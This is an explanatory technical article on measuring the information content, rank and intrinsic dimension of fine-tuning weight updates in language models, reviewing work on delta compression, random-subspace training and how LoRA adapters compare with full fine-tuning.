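# Information content and low rank of fine-tuning weight updates in language models

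## What does it mean to measure the information in a fine-tuning update?

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers, most of them in large matrices that multiply the input at each layer. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, which takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning then starts from this pretrained model, called the base model, and continues training on narrower material, such as conversations or mathematics problems. The delta, or weight update, is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights, entry by entry. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, write it for each matrix as Δ = W_fine − W_base.

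Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to questions, and an automatic check scores them for correctness, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running software tests. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls large-scale RLVR a key driver of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

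The simplest measure of the information in a delta is its size on disk. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take 7 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, or 14 gigabytes. (The difference between two 16-bit numbers can itself need more than 16 bits, but anyone who has the base model can store the new weight and subtract.) Real files are close to this size. The weights of Llama 2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, take up 13.48 GB. Liu and colleagues compressed the delta of a fine-tuned version to 1.24 GB with little loss in test scores. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, described a useful change to a smaller model in less than a kilobyte. The compressed Llama delta is more than a million times larger than that, but much of the gap comes from counting different things.

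The distance an update moves a model's weights is a poor guide to how much information the update contains. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of Olmo-3-7B, relative to their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). SFT moved them by about 15%, and RLVR, run directly on the base model, moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%. Even a small update can take many bits to specify, because its direction must be specified in a space of seven billion dimensions. The instruction "double every weight" takes one line to write, yet it moves the weights by 100% of their norm.

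### Rank and the singular value decomposition

Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. The simplest nonzero matrix is an outer product: take a column of numbers u and a row of numbers v, and let the entry in row i and column j be u_i × v_j. Every row is then a multiple of v, and the rank is 1. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of such pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, as do the v's, and the σ's (the singular values) run from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For example:

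```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 2  2 ]     [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 2  2 ]  +  [ -1   1 ]
```

The singular values here are 4 and 2, so the rank is 2. Dropping the component with singular value 2 leaves a rank-1 matrix with 80% of the original's squared Frobenius norm (16 out of 20).

Shrinking that smaller piece a hundredfold gives a matrix with 2.01 and 1.99 in the top row and 1.99 and 2.01 in the bottom row. Its singular values are 4 and 0.02, so its rank is still 2, although one direction accounts for nearly all of the matrix. Exact rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, and rounding the entries of a large matrix is usually enough to make all of them nonzero.

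Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that the deltas of four models after reinforcement learning or preference training had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. These deltas are therefore not exactly low-rank, but some of their singular values could still be much larger than others. Liu and colleagues measured this spread in one 4096 × 4096 delta, between Llama 2-7B and the chat model Vicuna, by adding up the share of variance that successive directions explain. They also judged the delta "fairly high rank".

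Low rank saves storage because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank r can be stored as r × 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At rank 16, that is 0.8% as many. LoRA, a popular alternative to full fine-tuning, limits the update's rank from the start by training a low-rank addition to frozen weights.

### Four counts that come apart

People who call an update "small" may be referring to any of four quantities, none of which determines the others: the number of weights that changed, the rank of the delta, the number of free parameters that training could adjust, and the description length in bits.

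A fine-tuning update can change few weights and still have high rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning or preference training in the models they examined, yet the updates they tested for rank had close to the maximum rank. Similarly, a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has only one nonzero entry per row but has full rank.

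The number of changed weights also depends on the number format. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives an example in which a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 4 × 10⁻⁵ before its stored value changes, while a typical training step moves it by about 3 × 10⁻⁶. About thirteen steps in the same direction would have to add up to change the stored value, so training programs usually keep a 32-bit master copy in which small steps can accumulate.

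Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how many weights changed during the same reinforcement learning steps in several storage formats, using a 30-billion-weight model. On average, each step changed 99.46% of the weights in 32-bit format, 0.61% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. These changes accumulate over a training run. Zhu and colleagues, using a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits, found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The two kinds of training do differ, but the share of weights that changed depends on the storage format as well as the update.

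The number of free parameters in an update can differ greatly from the number of bits needed to describe it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a striking example. Its method, MeZO, can adjust every weight without computing gradients in the usual way. At each step, the program uses a seeded generator to draw a random direction, with one number per weight. It shifts all the weights slightly along that direction and measures the training error, then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference between the two errors gives a slope, and the program moves the weights along the random direction in proportion to that slope.

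Anyone with the base model can rerun the generator and rebuild the fine-tuned weights from the seed and the list of slopes. For a 66-billion-weight model and 20,000 steps, at two bytes per slope, that list takes 40 kilobytes. Storing the same weight update at 16 bits per weight would take 132 GB. A LoRA adapter for a model of this size trains 19 million numbers and takes 38 MB. The seed and slopes are nearly a thousand times smaller than the adapter, even though they describe a run with about 3,500 times as many free parameters.

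The changes were useful, but they didn't always match those from ordinary full fine-tuning. On a 13-billion-weight model, MeZO or one of its variants with fewer trainable parameters came within 1% of full fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On CB, a small textual inference test, the best variant trailed full fine-tuning by 14 points.

Four invented updates to a single 4096 × 4096 matrix show how freely the counts can vary:

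| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Numbers set freely | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs (+1 or −1) from a 32-bit seed | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1 | 32 bits plus a short generator |
| Signs from 16.8 million coin tosses | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 16.8 million | about 16.8 million bits |
| Outer product of two vectors of random 16-bit numbers | 16.8 million | 1 | 8,192 | about 131,000 bits |
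| Random 16-bit numbers on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | about 66,000 bits |

A random sign matrix of this size almost certainly has full rank. The rank-1 matrix takes far more bits to specify than the full-rank matrix generated from a seed. With 64-bit entries, the rank-1 matrix could hold more than half a million bits.

### Bits relative to a decoder

The two sign matrices in the table would look alike to anyone who did not know the generator. Someone given the seeded matrix without its seed would probably report 16.8 million bits, even though 32 bits and a short program can rebuild it. Description length always assumes an agreed decoder. For fine-tuning, the decoder already holds the base model, so the description length covers only what has to be added to it.

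Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to behaviour in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by asking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Their definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes either length by at most a constant, the size of a translator between them.

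The constant is negligible compared with a gigabyte but can be much larger than a few hundred bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a Python interpreter with all its libraries as the decoder and do not count its size. They count 16 bits for each trained number in a standard adapter, plus the script that uses the adapter. Their scripts range from about 2,000 to 8,400 bits, so the longest is about a kilobyte. Aghajanyan and colleagues' figure of "less than a kilobyte" includes the trained numbers but not the code that expands them, so at that scale the choice of what to count matters as much as the model.

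No algorithm can find the shortest description of every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute the shortest description length of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of a working compression is therefore only an upper bound on the shortest description length, and a shorter description may exist.

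The training data often give a good upper bound on the information in a delta. Anyone who has the base model, the examples, the training code and the random seeds can repeat the fine-tuning and get the same delta, provided the arithmetic repeats exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, takes about 3 × 10⁷ bits, a hundredth of the 3 × 10⁹ bits needed to store one bit for every weight of the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3. For RLVR, the model's sampled answers don't need to be stored, because the decoder can generate them again. The decoder must redo the whole training run, but description length doesn't count computing time.

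Lower bounds need a different kind of experiment. Suppose researchers generate a million random bits, fine-tune a model until it reproduces them without error, and keep only the delta. The base model cannot have contained those bits beforehand, and a code has only about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of shortening them by k bits, so the delta must contain roughly a million bits or more. Experiments of this type measure capacity, the largest number of bits that a set of trainable parameters can store. An ordinary fine-tuning run may use very little of that capacity, so its delta can have a short description even when the capacity is large.

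### Engineering, generalisation and hidden behaviour

Engineers care about the size of a fine-tuning update because they have to store and move it. According to *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025), a server that switches between fully fine-tuned variants must load each model whole and keep large blocks of weights in GPU memory. A thousand variants of a 7-billion-weight model take 14 terabytes when stored whole. Storing one base model and a thousand deltas of the size that Liu and colleagues reached would take about 1.25 terabytes.

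Large-scale reinforcement learning adds network traffic, because the machines that train the model must keep sending new weights to the machines that generate answers. Hu and colleagues send only the changed bfloat16 values and their positions, which cuts this traffic by a factor of 32 to 54, or about 60 to 101 with further lossless compression. The receiving machines need an exact copy of the weights. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), a system for models with a trillion parameters, requires bit-exact deltas because each one builds on the last and a single error would persist in every later version. Liu and colleagues instead accept different weights as long as the model behaves much the same, which is easier to achieve and permits a shorter description.

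Theories of generalisation use description length to explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without merely memorising them. At most 2ᵇ different models can be described in b bits, and with enough examples, none of them is likely to score well by chance. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − p, error on new examples exceeds error on m independent training examples by at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2m).

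Aghajanyan and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to fine-tuning using intrinsic dimension, the number of free directions that training needs. On 363,000 question pairs, they reached 90% of full fine-tuning performance with 774 trained numbers. If 16 bits per number are enough, b is 12,384 and the formula limits the gap to at most 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. If b is instead the raw size of a delta for the same model, about 5.7 billion bits, the limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

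The same reasoning applies to anything that training may have unintentionally added to a model. If 40 kilobytes are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned weights exactly, everything that fine-tuning added, intended or not, fits into 40 kilobytes given the base model and the decoder. A compressed delta that only matches the original on benchmarks gives no such guarantee about the original, because compression may have removed behaviour that nobody tested. Even a firm limit of a few bits would offer only modest reassurance, since one bit can select between two complex patterns of behaviour that the base model already supports.

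Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related measure for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which is how much shorter the shortest program for a harmful task becomes with access to them. If the reduction is small, publishing the weights does little to make the task easier. But computing the reduction requires an estimate of the program's length without any pretrained model, and they have no good way to obtain one.

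## How many free directions does fine-tuning need?

One way to find out how many free parameters training needs is to take most of them away and see when it starts to fail. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, devised this test for small networks trained from scratch. They froze all D weights at their starting values, θ₀, and let training adjust only d numbers, θ_d, which a fixed random matrix P turned into a change to every weight:

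θ = θ₀ + P θ_d

Each of the d columns of P is a random direction in the space of all weights, and each trained number sets how far the network moves along one of them. Every weight can still change, but not independently of the others. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger d, and defined the intrinsic dimension, or d90, as the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary training.

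A toy problem shows why random directions can be enough. It has 1,000 adjustable numbers and ten conditions. The first hundred numbers must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. A random ten-dimensional subspace therefore almost certainly contains a solution, while a nine-dimensional one almost certainly doesn't. As expected, training in random subspaces first succeeded at d = 10 dimensions.

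On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights had a d90 of about 750. Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundancy. Training a network to balance a simulated pole required adjusting 4 numbers. When Li and colleagues shuffled the digit labels, so that a larger network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, d90 rose to 190,000.

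### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the test to fine-tuning. Here θ₀ is the base model, so setting all d numbers to zero gives the base model. They mainly tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models with hundreds of millions of weights, on two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, the set of 363,000 question pairs mentioned earlier, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

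At this size the matrix P is a problem. For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, it would fill 1.42 terabytes. The Fastfood transform gets a similar effect without storing the matrix. It combines random signs, a random reordering and random multipliers with two passes through a Hadamard matrix, which contains only +1 and −1 and has rows at right angles to one another. For four numbers, the Hadamard step adds them up with the signs ++++, then +−+−, ++−− and +−−+. Here is the whole procedure for d = 2 and a "model" of four weights, leaving out a final rescaling:

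```
two trained numbers, padded with zeros      1      2      0      0
random signs (+, −, +, +)                   1     −2      0      0
first Hadamard step                        −1      3     −1      3
random reordering                           3     −1     −1      3
random multipliers (0.5, −1, 2, 0.1)        1.5    1     −2      0.3
second Hadamard step                        0.8   −1.8    4.2    2.8
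```

The last line is the update to the four weights. A fast algorithm computes the Hadamard steps by repeated addition and subtraction, and a seed is enough to regenerate all the random parts.

The basic version of the method, Direct Intrinsic Dimension (DID), treats the weights as one long list. Structure-Aware Intrinsic Dimension (SAID) adds a trained scale λᵢ for each layer i, which multiplies that layer's part of the update. With m layers, the m scales count toward the d trained numbers, leaving d − m for the projection. Training can then concentrate the update in the layers that matter most for the task.

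For every model and dataset, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, spaced logarithmically, and searched over four learning rates each time. The d numbers also had to set the weights of the new layer that turns the model's output into a yes or a no. They arrived at these values of d90:

| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, SAID | QQP, DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
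| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

SAID needed fewer trainable parameters than DID in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Several values recur in the table, and neighbouring values (774, 896, 1,037, 1,200) are about 16% apart, which suggests that the search tested only a fixed grid of values. The difference between 1,608 and 1,861 would then be a single grid step.

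RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Base differ in both size and pretraining, so Aghajanyan and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by training a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they measured d90 on six tasks, searching for values between 100 and 4 million. d90 fell steadily as training went on, although pretraining never used the six datasets. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had a lower d90 throughout than ANLI, a much harder inference benchmark. Each checkpoint's target was 90% of its own score after full fine-tuning. Later checkpoints generally had higher targets but still needed fewer free directions to reach them.

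On MRPC, d90 also tended to fall with model size across eight model families. Pretraining models that differed only in size was too expensive, so differences in pretraining may account for part of the trend. Among models with around 100 million weights, d90 varied greatly with the pretraining recipe and was lowest for RoBERTa. In the MNIST networks, which had no pretraining, d90 hardly changed with size. Extra weights may therefore lower d90 only when pretraining has stored something useful in them.

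### From dimensions to bits

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC take 207 × 32 = 6,624 bits (828 bytes) at 32 bits each, plus a seed for the projection. If 16 bits each were enough, they would take 3,312 bits. So d90 gives an upper bound on description length only for a stated precision.

That bound can be very loose, as the shuffled digits show. A random label with ten possible values carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. The 190,000 trained numbers take 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, about 37 times as many. The network needed even less than the labels' full 166,000 bits, because it only had to get 90% of them right.

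For MRPC, 6,624 bits would be more than enough to list the yes-or-no label of every training example, so the small size of the update doesn't rule out memorising. The model's good scores on sentence pairs outside the training set are better evidence against memorising.

### What the 90% threshold concedes

Li and colleagues chose a 90% threshold because the dimension needed for 100% varied widely. Matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly as many trainable parameters as the network had weights. Reaching the last tenth of the score, which d90 leaves out, can therefore take more dimensions than reaching the first 90%.

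In a yes-or-no task, a model can reach the threshold with less than 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 85% after full fine-tuning, which sets the threshold at 0.9 × 85 = 76.5%. On MRPC, such a model would have to gain 9.5 of the 18 points between always answering yes and full fine-tuning, or 53%. If 77% of the pairs were paraphrases, always answering yes would be enough to reach the threshold.

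On a task such as writing out the answer to a mathematics problem, guessing contributes almost nothing toward the 90% threshold. It is therefore hard to compare the d90 values of two tasks without knowing what a trivial answer would score on each.

### Random directions and chosen ones

The particular random draw of P matters little, since Li and colleagues found only small differences on MNIST between random projections of the same size. The kind of subspace has a much larger effect. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its directions from the path of ordinary training and used an order of magnitude fewer dimensions than random subspaces, with almost the same accuracy as regular training. In the small experiments of *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), pruned networks, in which most weights are zero and fine-tuning adjusts the rest,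 often reached a low training error with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed.

But chosen directions also contain information. Someone who already has the delta can make it the only column of P and reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly with a single trained number. The dimension is then 1, but P contains all the information in the delta. Random directions need more trained numbers, but they can be regenerated from a seed, so they are a fairer test of how much information training has to supply.

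How many random directions a task needs depends on the shape of the training error around a good solution. Studies of deep networks commonly find that the error rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. A random subspace therefore has to contain a point close to the solution along the steep directions, but distance along the flat ones matters little. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a geometric explanation by Larsen and colleagues by adding the position of the starting point. In its formula, two problems with the same curvature and the same distance from start to solution can need different numbers of random directions, depending on whether the solution lies along steep or flat directions from the start. Pretraining could lower d90 by starting fine-tuning closer to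 a solution or by making more of the surrounding directions flat, and d90 alone can't distinguish these two effects.

Even when a subspace contains a good solution, training may fail to find it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* therefore treats the measured dimension as an estimate that depends on the optimiser and the chosen tolerance. According to Cheng and colleagues, Gressmann and colleagues found that a fixed projection could hinder optimisation, so they drew new random directions during training. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected the true dimension to be much lower than their own estimates.

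### Models that write out their answers

Sorting sentence pairs into two classes is a narrow test for a language model. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured the dimension of mathematical reasoning on GSM8K, using Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Because random projections of the whole model are hard to optimise at this scale, they counted the trained numbers in a LoRA adapter, varying its rank and the matrices it covered. They kept the problems the same and changed the form of the solutions in the training data. The 4-billion-weight model needed the following adapter sizes to reach 63% accuracy on the training problems:

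| Form of the training solutions | Trained numbers (millions) | Accuracy over six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Program that an interpreter runs | 1.49 | 46.2% |
| Free explanation by a larger Gemma model | 2.05 | 42.0% |
| Explanation in one or two sentences | 3.92 | 32.6% |
| Terse equations | 532.81 | 22.1% |
| Final answer only | 5,246.16 | 7.2% |

The smallest of these figures is about 7,000 times RoBERTa-Large's 207, but much of that gap may come from the method. Even the smallest adapter tested, with rank 1 on two matrices per layer, has hundreds of thousands of parameters for a model this size, so a result in the hundreds was impossible. The largest figure exceeds the number of weights in the model because, at full rank, an adapter's two factors have more parameters than the matrix they modify.

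Prasad and colleagues treat such counts as upper bounds and rely on their ranking. Across 14 solution formats, lower dimensions tended to accompany higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% or 70% of the best first-epoch training accuracy barely changed either correlation.

Wrong solutions in the training data raised the dimension, much as shuffled digit labels did. When half of the short explanations led to a wrong answer, the dimension rose from 3.92 million to 2.7 billion. A single figure for "school mathematics" would therefore mean little. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025), which uses random subspaces to bound the error on new data, describes the dimension as a property of both the model and the data.

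The number needed also falls less regularly with model size here. With free explanations by the larger Gemma model, the 4-billion-weight model needed 2.05 million numbers and the 1-billion-weight model 7.34 million. With programs, the 4-billion-weight model needed more, 1.49 million against 1.03 million. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the 4-billion-weight model had to reach 63% and the 1-billion-weight model only 24.3%.

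A different restriction on training gives much lower counts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained a single vector for each layer, which the model adds to its internal state at every position of every input. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers (about 80 kilobytes at 16 bits each), while a rank-8 LoRA adapter contains 9.2 million. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 74.6% with the vectors, 74.5% with the adapters and 62.0% with neither. These tasks, too, have labelled answers, although some test difficult reasoning. TinyLoRA, an adapter for reinforcement learning, trains far fewer numbers still.

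Gröger and colleagues also trained updates with no limit on rank to make models answer in a certain language or format, or apply a simple rule to the input. These updates spread over many directions, with a median stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value) of 47. They produced the target behaviour about as often as rank-8 adapters did, so unrestricted training can use a much higher rank than the behaviour requires.

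### Directions shared by many adapters

If many tasks could use the same well-chosen directions, those directions would need to be stored only once. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction task. For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all the adapters, subtracted an average and computed a singular value decomposition. Most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions.

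They then rebuilt individual adapters from the leading directions alone. These adapters performed well, even on tasks not used to find the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did far worse. The shared form took a nineteenth of the memory needed for the 500 separate adapters.

However, an adapter with 16 directions takes more than 16 numbers to describe. The directions are for the rows or columns of a weight matrix, and each adapter still needs its own coefficients for every matrix. With 16 directions for the rows and 16 for the columns, each matrix needs 256 coefficients.

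Some of the sharing may have little to do with the tasks. A LoRA update is a product BA, and A normally starts random. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) compared adapters for Llama 2-7B trained on classification and on summarisation. Their A matrices were very similar when training started from the same random seed but had little in common when the seeds differed, even for the same task. The B matrices were more alike, so this objection applies mainly to A. If the Mistral adapters started from a common A, that could also help explain why the shared directions worked for adapters outside the original set.

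Kaushik and colleagues also report shared directions in complete weights, including those of 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. But their procedure subtracts an average for each row or column, not the base weights, so part of what the 50 models share may be the model they started from. Their theory gives conditions under which one can estimate a shared subspace, and they say the theory doesn't prove that such a subspace exists in these networks.

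They also used image classifiers to test whether shared directions help with new tasks. They froze the directions and trained only about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% after full training. On a set of flower photographs, it was 90.1% compared with 98.8%. Both results pass the 90% threshold, although the error rate on the flowers was about eight times as high as after full training.

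## When does a low-rank adapter match full fine-tuning?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) grew out of the work on intrinsic dimension. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took Aghajanyan and colleagues' results as a hint that the update to each weight matrix might also have a low rank. Those results left open whether a low-rank update would work, because an update in a random subspace may have only 207 trained numbers but spreads over all the weights and will usually have full rank.

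For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially matches the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the other. With a random A, B changes at the first step, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero. The constant α scales the update. BA is a sum of r outer products, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average and keeps the first steps about the same size at every rank.

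In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the matrices of the attention layers (which let the model draw on earlier tokens) are 12,288 × 12,288, with 151 million entries each. A rank-1 adapter for one of them has 12,288 + 12,288 = 24,576 numbers. Adapting two such matrices in each of the 96 layers means training 192 × 24,576 numbers, or about 4.7 million, which is 0.003% of the model's size.

Hu, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3 with rank-1 adapters on these matrices turned 73.4% of the questions in WikiSQL into the right database query, compared with 73.8% after full fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, a test of textual inference, the adapters scored 91.3% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. Raising the rank to 64 changed each score by 0.1 points, no more than the usual variation between random seeds. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 shared their leading direction but had little else in common, so the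 remaining directions may have been mostly noise. Hu, Shen and colleagues didn't expect a low rank to work for every task, and suggested that it would probably fail for a task in a language that pretraining had not covered.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a test of T5-base, a small model, on more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. It also cites a 2022 finding that researchers who had earlier reported parity chose the best checkpoint using the same data on which they reported results, and rarely tested whether differences were significant.

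### Code and mathematics

Sorting sentence pairs is easy for a model with billions of weights, so it can hide a difference between two training methods. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, chose harder material. They trained Llama 2-7B on code and on mathematics, either with billions of tokens of raw text (continued pretraining) or with about a hundred million tokens of questions and answers (instruction tuning). They tried ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all the main matrices and searched for the best learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, for each method. These are the best scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on GSM8K:

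| Training | Tokens in the dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 14.7 billion | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 73 million | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 103 million | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens did about as well as the adapter on 20 billion. In instruction tuning, the adapter matched full fine-tuning, but on code it did so only at the highest rank. After four passes through the code data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. On mathematics, rank 64 already reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer to the pretraining data than code is. On a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, even the lower ranks matched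 full fine-tuning.

After continued pretraining on code, the adapters also did less damage to other abilities. Biderman and colleagues averaged three tests of common sense and general knowledge, and the average was 61.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. Training on mathematics caused about the same amount of forgetting with either method.

It is unclear how much of this pattern is due to LoRA itself. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced it when each method used the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. But full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, and when the comparison covered a range of rates, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. This suggests that forgetting less is more a consequence of how hard the model is trained, but the experiments used GPT-2, a much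 smaller model, and the same optimiser as in pretraining, so they don't settle the matter for Llama 2-7B.

### Where low ranks fall behind

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, made a broader comparison. It covers Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of several sizes and adapter ranks from 1 to 512. In the supervised experiments, the models trained for a single pass on Tulu3, a set of instructions, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning. The team measured log loss rather than test scores. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. It changes smoothly, so it shows small differences that a benchmark with 164 problems would miss.

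For every rank, the team trained at many learning rates and recorded the lowest loss that any of them had reached at each step. With full fine-tuning and high ranks, the curves nearly coincided, and the loss fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Adapters with lower ranks followed the same line for a while and then left it, and the lower the rank, the sooner they left. They didn't hit a floor. They went on learning, but more slowly. (On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA ended slightly ahead of full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly behind on the other.)

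A small replication by the AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) found the same pattern on clinical note writing. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (a fit over 14 models gave a factor of 9.8), so a comparison that used the same rate for both would handicap one of them. Thinking Machines Lab has no good explanation for this factor. A simple theoretical argument gives the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly reports that many proposed improvements to LoRA performed about as well as the original on mathematical reasoning once each had a well-chosen learning rate.

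The best value for the constant α is less clear. Biderman and colleagues found that, at rank 256, α = 512 did much better than α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for all ranks and couldn't improve on it. With the common optimiser Adam, changing α isn't equivalent to changing the learning rate alone. Quadrupling α has the same effect as doubling the learning rate only if the random starting values in A double too. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the relationship between rank and the best learning rate depends on the starting values and the multiplier. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an analysis by Kalajdzievski in which the factor α/r shrinks the gradients too much at high rank, while α/√r does not. Some reports that found no benefit from extra rank may therefore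 have used settings that prevented high-rank adapters from using it.

LoRA also differed from full fine-tuning in two ways unrelated to the adapter's size. The first involves batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This is probably because LoRA trains two factors whose gradients depend on each other, which is a different process from training the matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches anyway.

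Which matrices were adapted mattered more in practice. Each layer contains attention matrices and a larger block called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Hu, Shen and colleagues had adapted only attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab found that attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, although each had about 0.25 billion trained parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. The suggested reason is that, early in fine-tuning, how much training on one token changes the prediction of another depends on the dot product of their gradients, and the layers with the most weights contribute most to that product. An adapter that omits those layers therefore learns differently from full fine-tuning from the start, whatever its rank.

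### How much can an adapter hold?

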